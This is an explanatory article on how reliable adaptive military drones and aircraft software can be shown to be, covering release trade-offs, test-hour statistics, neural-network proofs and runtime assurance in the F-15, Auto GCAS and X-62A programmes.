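Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia uses AI to make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine has lost, because machines decide in microseconds and human control can take minutes, hours or days. He was talking about decisions in combat, but delays in releasing software also do harm, because a drone that spends four months in trials may be designed to resist jammers that the enemy replaced a month before the trials ended.

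Whether a system is dependable also depends on which failures people find acceptable, and a force under attack may accept many from a cheap drone. A guidance module from The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Losing one matters far less than losing a $1 million V-BAT.

Suppose a force flies 100 resupply drones a week. Jamming is now so heavy that only 20 arrive, and a new version of the software would get 60 through. The engineers could test it for another week or release it now, with a 10% chance that it contains a fault that stops every drone until crews return to the old version a week later. Immediate release would yield an average of 54 deliveries that week (0.9 × 60), compared with 20 if the engineers kept testing. Releasing now would be the better choice unless the chance of such a fault exceeded two in three.

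The result depends on how badly the old version is doing. If 50 drones already arrived each week and the update would raise this to 55, a 10% risk of a bad update would be slightly too high, because expected arrivals would fall to 0.9 × 55 = 49.5. The calculation counts only deliveries, so it would not justify the release if the possible fault could send drones into a village. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that when drones fly 200 kilometres on their own, an error along the way could threaten friendly troops or civilians.

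### Five drones with the same software

A force can also compensate for unreliable drones by sending several. Suppose a unit needs one package of medicine, and five drones each carry one. Each drone arrives with probability 0.5, and the drones succeed or fail independently. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, so

P(at least one arrives) = 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

Five mediocre drones are more likely to deliver the medicine than one excellent drone that arrives 90% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the unit needs more than one package, because the chance that at least two arrive is 0.81.

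Sending more drones can make up for those that are lost, but it also increases the risk to bystanders. If each flight has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander, five flights have a chance of about five in 1,000.

The 0.97 also depends on independence, which is doubtful when all five drones use the same radio and the same software. A change in jamming that defeats one can defeat them all, and so can a bad update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let *c* be the chance that such an event stops every drone on the mission, and *s* the chance that a drone arrives when no such event occurs. Then

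P(at least one arrives) = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − s)⁵)

The table keeps each drone's overall chance of arriving at 0.5, so that (1 − c) × s = 0.5 in every row.

| Chance of a common cause (c) | Chance of arrival otherwise (s) | At least one of five arrives | At least one of ten arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

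With a 20% chance that a common cause makes all the drones fail, the mission fails about one time in five instead of one in 32, and doubling the number of drones hardly helps. The success rate per drone is 50% in every row, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Crews would have to record which drones flew together and whether they failed together.

Russian developers fitted Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale, which extended the drones' range and helped them reach Ukrainian supply lines. Every drone that relied on Starlink depended on SpaceX continuing to provide access. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War soon reported that Russia's ability to hit those supply lines was declining.

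Ukraine had more than 500 companies making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, but their different airframes can contain the same guidance module. Dozens of manufacturers use The Fourth Law's module, and another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software to drone makers by late 2024, according to Hunder. A fault in one of these products could affect drones from many factories.

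A force can reduce the risk by updating only part of its fleet at a time. In the example with *c* = 0.2, suppose the common cause is a bad update and two of the five drones still have the old software, which otherwise works as well as the new. The chance that at least one drone arrives rises back to 0.97. This does not help if the enemy's jammers already defeat the old version, which may be why the engineers wrote the update. Using different radios would help against jamming, but Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* reports that common frequencies are jammed more and hardware for rarer ones is harder to find. Each additional combination of radio and software also needs its own tests.

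## How much test hours and proofs can show: a fleet of 100 vehicles

When engineers release new software every few weeks, each version is in service only briefly, which limits how much anyone can learn about it. Suppose an army has 100 identical uncrewed supply vehicles that run day and night, and its engineers load new software onto all of them every Monday. A real fleet would run for fewer hours, since vehicles stop for fuel and repairs.

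### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

Let the vehicles fail at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. As with the patrol drone, the probability of a run without failures falls exponentially with its length:

P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt)

If testers see no failures in t hours, λ is probably small, but it may not be zero. The usual method is to rule out every rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies exp(−λt) = 0.05, so

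λ = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t

If a test of t hours produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t per hour. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 hours, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take one vehicle running continuously about three and a half years. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, they need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one vehicle. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/t, so testers would then need about 47,000 hours to support the first claim.

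*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how demanding the test was: a vehicle worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as the probability that the vehicle is better than the bound. That probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

### One week for each version

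In a week, 100 vehicles running without pause accumulate 100 × 168 = 16,800 hours. If none of them fails, the bound is

3 / 16,800 ≈ 0.00018 failures per hour

or 1.8 failures in 10,000 hours. At that rate the fleet would average three failures a week. After a perfect week, then, the army still could not rule out a version that fails three times in an average week. If the failures in question were fatal collisions, that would be 156 a year.

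| Time between updates | Hours on each version | 95% upper bound after no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 2,400 | 1 in 800 hours |
| 1 week | 16,800 | 1 in 5,600 hours |
| 4 weeks | 67,200 | 1 in 22,400 hours |
| 1 year | 876,000 | 1 in 292,000 hours |
| 10 years | 8,760,000 | 1 in 2.9 million hours |

The fleet would have to run the same software version for 12.5 days to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, and for about 3,400 years to show a rate of one in a billion hours.

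The army also has the full 16,800 hours only on Sunday night, just before it replaces the version, so during the week the vehicles operate on less evidence than the table suggests. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), by an IEEE working group on verification, raises the same difficulty about a requirement of less than one accident per million hours, because gathering enough real-world data to check it would mean fielding unverified systems for a long time. The 100 vehicles would need almost three and a half years on one version to gather that much data.

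Simulation can supply more hours. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. A thousand simulated vehicles would give the army 168,000 hours a week and lower the bound tenfold, but the lower bound would apply only to the simulated conditions. If the simulator left out jamming or mud, the bound would not cover the failures they cause.

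### The two papers of 1993

Two papers from 1993 are the standard sources for this argument. Both considered very strict requirements, such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

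In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. The average wait would be 11,415 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000.

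Both papers also examined possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, measure how fast the software improves, and extrapolate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw improvement slow down in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only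 about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so even drones with separately written software can have common-cause failures. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough.

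Littlewood and Strigini also state the problem without confidence levels. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. If the army kept the same software after a week without a failure, the probability of a second failure-free week would be only about one half. They note that an observer needs strong, well-founded initial beliefs to justify better odds.

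Testing is still useful for military vehicles, because few of them have to meet aviation's limit. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on advanced technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that protect against the system's own faults. They also describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate safety mechanisms if they needed greater reliability. Testers can show that a system meets requirements of about that size. With weekly updates, however, even 100 vehicles fall just short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours.

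### Counting hours from earlier versions

Monday's version is usually not a completely new program, so discarding all earlier hours seems wasteful. If the fleet ran for 52 weeks without a failure and every hour counted, the army would have 873,600 hours and an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 290,000 hours, 52 times lower than the bound from one week. To count all the hours in full, engineers have to show that no update made the vehicles more likely to fail.

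That is especially hard for a retrained neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions probably cannot support reliability claims about machine-learned components, because people cannot explain the models well enough. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and the partial fix to the Patriot's clock may have been a bad one.

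Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for giving earlier hours partial credit. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and then updates them with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which nobody can justify in full detail. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal". Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit such a statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

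For a test without failures, let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at or below a goal ε, and let p be the less ambitious rate that the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and only just above p otherwise. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then

θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles without a fatality would support the claim that the cars cause no more fatalities per mile than American drivers did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The usual 3/t method requires 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million, so the approach does not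 always reduce the testing required.

They then supposed that a first version had driven its 69 million miles and that engineers replaced it. The number of further miles depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong grounds for believing the old version very safe but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

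The same formula gives a rough answer for the supply vehicles. Suppose the army wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 hours. Its engineers were 90% sure that last week's version met a goal of one failure in 100,000 hours, and that version then ran for 16,800 hours without a failure. If they are 99% sure that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further hours. If they are 95% sure, it needs about 6,600 hours, which takes the fleet nearly three days. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 21,700 hours, or nine days, so the next update arrives before the fleet can complete them.

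The result therefore depends on how well the engineers can justify a number like 99%. A good record of past updates justifies it only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other information, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, 99% confidence requires 98 harmless updates in a row, which would take almost two years of weekly updates, and somebody would have to establish that each one was harmless. Knowing what an update changed can justify confidence sooner. Zhao and colleagues also suggest basing the initial belief partly on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the vehicle.

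The method also assumes that every mile driven with a given version has the same chance of failure, independent of the other miles. Its answer is conservative only for the question that the assessor asks. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case starting probabilities for one question can give an overly optimistic answer to another. A commander may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the fleet will get through next week without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case answers for that kind of question.

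### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover conditions so rare that 100 vehicles would not meet them in centuries. Take a very small network that turns two sensor readings, x and y, into a steering command u. Both readings lie between 0 and 1, and a negative u would steer the vehicle towards an obstacle:

u = 3·max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x − y)

To prove that u is never negative, a program can start with rough limits. The first term is at least 0 and the second subtracts at most 2, so u is at least −2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the program splits the problem into two cases. When x is at least y, the formula simplifies to u = x + 5y, and when x is smaller than y, it simplifies to u = 3x + 3y. Neither can be negative, so the property is proved for every possible pair of readings without testing any of them.

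Suppose Monday's update changes the weight 2 to 3.1. When x is at least y, the formula becomes u = −0.1x + 6.1y, which is negative at x = 1 and y = 0, so the property is now false. The old proof does not apply to the new network. The dangerous readings make up less than 1% of the range, so 100 randomly chosen tests would have a 44% chance of missing them all.

Bounding and splitting are also the core techniques of the program that won a yearly competition for neural-network verification tools in 2026. Splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each unit of the kind in the example can double the number, so a network with 300 such units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases. Tighter bounds let a tool rule out most of them in groups, but sometimes too many remain.

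### A collision-avoidance system under proof

ACAS Xu is a system that issues turn commands to an uncrewed aircraft when another aircraft approaches. Its designers first computed a very large table of rules, and a later proposal compressed this table about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks of 300 units each. Researchers have proved many properties of these networks, for example that they command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each such property covers a single decision, so proving it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move and on the decisions in the following seconds.

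Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that no collisions could occur. They started from every near-collision state, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time. The system would be safe if no chain of states led back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. They considered all headings, with speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder.

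To make the search finite, they rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so the program could run the networks on every grid point. A finer grid requires much more computation, because each point combines five quantities and halving the spacing of all five creates 32 times as many points. They also assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed every instruction immediately.

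Even so, the proof failed for the full range of speeds. As Bak and Tran refined the grid, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, led to near collisions. The search was useful because ordinary testing might have missed these encounters. Bak and Tran did obtain a proof under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, but only for the version with rounded inputs. That proof does not cover an intruder that turns, as an enemy aircraft probably would.

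Larger networks are even harder to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that neural-network verification "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts". Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 benchmarks include image-recognition networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu, but a typical image-recognition task is to prove that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer. Proofs of this kind for 100 pictures of trucks do not establish that the network will recognise the next truck.

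### What has to match the proof

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, which can differ from the vehicle even in small details. Many verification tools treat real numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the Patriot's clock shows that such rounding can matter in practice. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules in 2026 because the rounding allowance in earlier years could in principle let two contradictory answers both count as correct. They say that fixed software versions and hardware now make the results reproducible, but that borderline cases still depend on how a computer carries out the arithmetic.

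The physical parts can also differ from their description. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm meant to grasp debris in space. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements and checked them with proofs, simulation and monitors. When they moved to a physical testbed, they found gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

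When updates are frequent, proofs have one advantage over test hours because a computer can repeat them. In the competition, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, so retraining a network creates a new problem. But each tool had at most six hours on a single rented machine for a whole set of related problems. If the supply vehicles' networks were small enough, engineers could rerun every proof between Sunday night and Monday morning, whereas they could not repeat 30,000 hours of driving in that time. They would need a plan for proofs that failed or ran out of time.

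Sometimes they can reuse an old proof after an update. If they had proved that the steering command is always at least 0.5, and could also prove that the update changes it by no more than 0.3 for any input, the updated command would always be at least 0.2. To prove the limit on the change, a tool has to compare the old and new networks. The competition's new format for stating properties, unlike the old one, allows for more than one network.

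A proof of one property also doesn't establish the failure rate of the whole vehicle, and the vehicle may still fail on rare inputs after a week of driving without failures. This is a reason to combine proofs with testing, as proposals for licensing autonomous systems do.

### Three assumptions behind the evidence

Test hours and proofs support trust in a fielded system only if it is the same system that engineers examined, it is used under the same operational profile, and the specification adequately describes what people need. Adaptation in the field makes all three conditions harder to meet.

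**The same system.** Weekly updates already break the assumption that all the hours come from the same system, but the 100 vehicles are still copies of one another. If each vehicle learned on board, there would be 100 different systems with 168 hours each. A week without failures would then support a bound of only one failure in 56 hours for any single vehicle, and the vehicle would have changed during that week. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a learning system should itself determine how far its changes have weakened the original verification, and warn its users. They acknowledge that if a system could update its own verification, engineers would have to verify that ability too.

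**The same operational profile.** Suppose the vehicles fail once every 100,000 hours on roads and once every 500 hours in rubble. If they spend 2% of their time in rubble, they fail about once every 20,000 hours. If the front moves into a city and they spend half their time in rubble, they fail about once every 1,000 hours, although the software is the same. The 16,800 hours also come from a single week, so the weather and enemy tactics may have been the same throughout.

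Adaptation makes this worse because engineers often write an update in response to new conditions, so the system and its profile change together. Commanders may also send an improved vehicle into places they previously avoided. Statistical methods can give some credit for hours from another environment. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a car moved from winter to easier summer conditions, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less. The example assumes 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse, which an army moving to a harder front could rarely claim. It also keeps the car's software fixed, and the paper leaves simultaneous changes of software and environment to future work. An onboard monitor can at least check whether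 the vehicle is still in conditions that testers covered.

**An adequate specification.** "No failures" means that observers recorded none. If they recognise only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a week with no recorded failures doubles to 3.6 in 10,000 hours. Recognising failures requires a description of correct behaviour. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous systems a significant bottleneck for verification in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops. Leahy and colleagues write that what seems obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write down as requirements.

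A system that adapts can also start doing things its specification doesn't cover. A supply vehicle might learn that following closely behind another one is the easiest way through rubble. Deliveries would arrive on time and testers would record no failures, but the vehicles would bunch together and become a better target for artillery. Neither more test hours nor a proof would reveal the problem unless somebody first added a requirement about the distance between vehicles.

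## Runtime assurance in aircraft flown by adaptive software

Weekly updates arrive faster than they can be tested, and a proof about one version of the network does not carry over to the next. Runtime assurance is a form of fault tolerance that leaves the changing software unproven and puts a small, fixed protection around it. A monitor checks the system in operation and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller before the system breaks a stated limit.

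Three American aircraft programmes have used runtime assurance with different main controllers. In NASA's modified F-15, a neural network learned during flight. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes over from human pilots. AI agents that engineers can replace between flights fly the X-62A, a converted F-16.

### When the backup has to take over

The arrangement has four parts:

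1. The main controller flies the aircraft. Nobody has fully verified it, and engineers may change it often.
2. The monitor measures the aircraft's state and predicts whether the backup could still rescue it.
3. The backup is a simple controller or manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as rolling the wings level and pulling up.
4. The switching rule determines when the backup takes control and when it gives control back.

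If the monitor waited until the aircraft reached its limit, the backup would act too late. As an illustration, take an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to take effect and then produces a net upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, which a pilot would feel as about 5 g (five times normal weight). The height lost is

100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres

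The switch therefore has to happen more than 175 metres above the ground. The required height changes with the situation:

| Situation | Height lost in recovery |
| --- | --- |
| The dive described above | 175 m |
| The delay is 1 second | 225 m |
| The aircraft needs an extra second to roll upright | 275 m |
| A heavy load halves the upward acceleration | 300 m |
| The descent rate is 200 m/s | 600 m |

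A single switching height would not suit every dive. If engineers set it at 600 metres for the fastest dive, the backup would interrupt the original dive 425 metres higher than necessary. The monitor can instead calculate the recovery from the aircraft's current state. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit monitoring, because it projects the vehicle's path forward. An explicit monitor checks the current state against a formula that defines the acceptable states.

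The calculation uses height, speed and the performance of the backup, but nothing about how the main controller works. If the backup can recover from every state in which the monitor might switch, engineers can therefore verify the monitor and backup once and then replace the main controller as often as every week. They would have to check again if the aircraft itself changed, because a heavier camera, for example, could reduce the acceleration of 40 metres per second squared even if the software stayed the same.

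### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA wanted an aircraft that would stay controllable after damage, so it added a neural network's output to the commands of an F-15's conventional controller. The network compared the aircraft's response with the desired response and adjusted its own weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference.

The network ran on a single processor with no duplicate, so one fault could have sent a sudden, extreme command to the control surfaces. NASA therefore put the safety monitors in the aircraft's existing flight computers, which had four redundant channels and also held the conventional controller. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how the first monitor failed. It disconnected the network if a measurement such as acceleration went out of limits. When engineers inserted an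 extreme nose-up command, evidently in the simulator, the monitor tripped at 6 g as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The monitor acted too late, as it would if it started the pull-up below 175 metres. In a similar test of roll, the monitor did not trip because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, though the engineers considered the response unacceptable.

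A second monitor checked the network's commands, which change before the aircraft's motion does. It kept a moving window around the commands. Inside the window, the network could move the control surfaces at full speed. If the commands kept pushing in one direction, they reached the edge of the window, where the monitor slowed them and signaled the network to stop learning. If the push lasted another 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the conventional controller took over. With this monitor, the peak in the same test was about 2.3 g.

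The engineers tested the monitor by repeating a simulated manoeuvre and inserting an extreme command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one test with a simulated control failure, the acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the monitor and 11 g without it. Without it, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded twice the design limit.

Larson and colleagues also report that in a few cases the monitor was "too efficient" and disconnected the network almost as soon as the network engaged. This happened with the largest simulated failures, when a pilot would presumably want the most help. The problem went away when the engineers used recorded control inputs from real pilots, because the pilots compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. A monitor's rate of false alarms therefore depends on how the aircraft is flown.

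The flights took place in early 2006. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report six tests in which the network learned while a pilot held formation with another aircraft. To simulate damage, the flight computers held the left half of the horizontal tail fixed at one of three positions, and two pilots each flew with all three. The pilots rated the aircraft's handling on a scale where 1 is best and anything below 4 is good.

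| Position of the locked tail surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 3 (5 on his first attempt) | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning improved the rating in only one of the six tests. In two tests, Pilot B rocked the aircraft from side to side while trying to hold it steady. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to a weight that fed roll movements into the pitch control. Adjusting another weight would have cancelled the effect, but that weight barely changed. The designers had set the network to ignore small errors so that it would not learn too much from them, and the errors in roll were small enough to be ignored.

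The two pilots flew the same aircraft with the same simulated damage, but the network learned different things from them. Hours flown with one pilot would therefore have been weak evidence of how the aircraft would behave with the other. The network was apparently still engaged at the end of each task, so the monitors did not prevent the rocking. They guarded against excessive loads and extreme commands, but an aircraft can also fly badly when neither occurs.

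### Taking over from the pilot

Auto GCAS guards against failures of the human pilot, a main controller that no engineer can verify. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in the F-16, and that hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A 2011 paper cited there describes a version for aircraft with analogue flight controls.

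No part of this arrangement learns, but the pilot's behaviour changes between flights and from minute to minute. The protection works without a model of the pilot's intentions, so in principle it could supervise a neural network in the same way.

It is difficult to decide when the system should take over, because a pilot who will pull up in time and one who is unconscious can fly the same path for a while. Suppose a pilot on a low-level attack descends at 100 metres per second and begins a gentle pull-up of 20 metres per second squared at a height of 280 metres. He will level off at 30 metres. If the system switches to the backup only at the last moment the backup can still recover, it never interferes with him, because the backup pulls up harder and needs less height throughout. If engineers add a safety margin of 100 metres, the system takes over almost at once, although he was in no danger.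 A smaller margin avoids this but leaves less room for errors in the terrain map.

### The X-62A from 2023 to 2026

The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it to test software. In 2023, algorithms began flying it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard.

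The most detailed public results on its runtime assurance come from September 2024. Singletary and colleagues tested a system called Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot trying to break the limits on purpose. Guardrails does not switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = exp(−β × m)

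Here *m* is the smallest margin to the limit that would remain if the backup took over now, and β is a setting engineers choose. The monitor computes *m* by simulating the backup several seconds ahead. The backup must also end in a state it can hold safely, such as level flight.

In the dive from the earlier example, the margin is the aircraft's height minus 175 metres. With an illustrative β of 0.01 per metre, the backup has 5% of the control at 475 metres, 37% at 275 metres and all of it at 175 metres. With a larger β, the pilot would keep most of the control until a lower height, and the backup would then take over more suddenly.

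In the flight tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. The limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the boundary even when the pilot turned towards the boundary or pulled hard on the stick. In one test he tried repeatedly for ten minutes to breach them.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, although the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They had limited the command rather than the load, and the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model predicted. The model treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. The aircraft bounced gently when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to act quite far above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly, which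 none of the limits prohibited. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety systems, but the paper describes these shortcomings openly.

In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, learned agents steered the X-62A towards a crewed T-38 jet using data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. According to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the Air Force and the company did not reveal the tests until 4 August.

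A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, bears more directly on runtime assurance. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which carries the school's own text, reports that engineers added a third-party agent and tested improved rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Runtime assurance is meant to allow this combination of a replaceable controller and a fixed set of limits. Engineers completed the ground tests for both programmes within three months.

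All the test flights also carry a safety pilot who can take control, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The published results count intercepts, but for judging dependability it would be more useful to know how often the safety rules intervened, how often the pilot did, and how often either was needed but came too late. The 2024 flights tested the protection against a human's unsafe commands, and a learned agent may be unsafe in other ways. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes testing the protection against a learned agent in simulation, where a neural network flew an X-62A towards another aircraft and the protection had to steer it away.

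The X-62A's next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. The aircraft that benefit from this research may have no seat for a safety pilot. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force was nearing a possible decision on the second stage of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. On those jets, the safety pilot's job would have to be done by an automatic protection or by an operator using a data link that an enemy can jam.

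### How often the protection works

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues has a measure for this, called coverage. It is the probability that a protection works, given that the fault or error it is meant to handle has occurred. If the main controller creates dangerous situations at a rate D and the protection has coverage C, then

accident rate = D × (1 − C)

If a controller creates a dangerous situation every 100 flight hours, and the monitor and backup prevent an accident in 99% of these situations (a coverage of 0.99), the aircraft would have an accident about every 10,000 hours. If an update made dangerous situations ten times as common, accidents would occur about every 1,000 hours, even with the same monitor and backup. Verifying the monitor and backup once therefore makes the main controller's quality less important, but it still matters unless coverage is almost perfect.

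Coverage is hard to measure because doing so requires many dangerous situations. Fourteen successes in 14 attempts show with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 81% (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). The Guardrails pilot made more than one attempt in some scenarios, so the evidence is somewhat stronger, provided the small excesses in load do not count as failures. To support a claim of 99.9% at the same confidence level, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. NASA's method of inserting 40 commands per manoeuvre would produce that many from 75 simulated manoeuvres, but the reliability of the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy. Counting rescued pilots would not measure the coverage of Auto GCAS, because the count leaves out the dives in which the system failed.

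An update can also change coverage. Suppose the old controller's mistakes were all shallow dives, and the protection caught 99% of them. If the new controller tends to roll upside down first, that figure is weak evidence of how many of its mistakes the protection will catch. A proof that the backup works from every allowed state, whatever the main controller commanded, avoids this problem. The proof still depends on a model of the aircraft, and in the Guardrails tests that model was slightly wrong about the load.

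Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why coverage falls short. The protection can contain faults of its own, or the faults that occur can differ from those its designers assumed. Ordinary V&V can look for faults in the protection, which is easier when the monitor is small. Wrong assumptions about which faults will occur are harder to catch in advance, and they often concern sensors.

### False readings and unsafe backups

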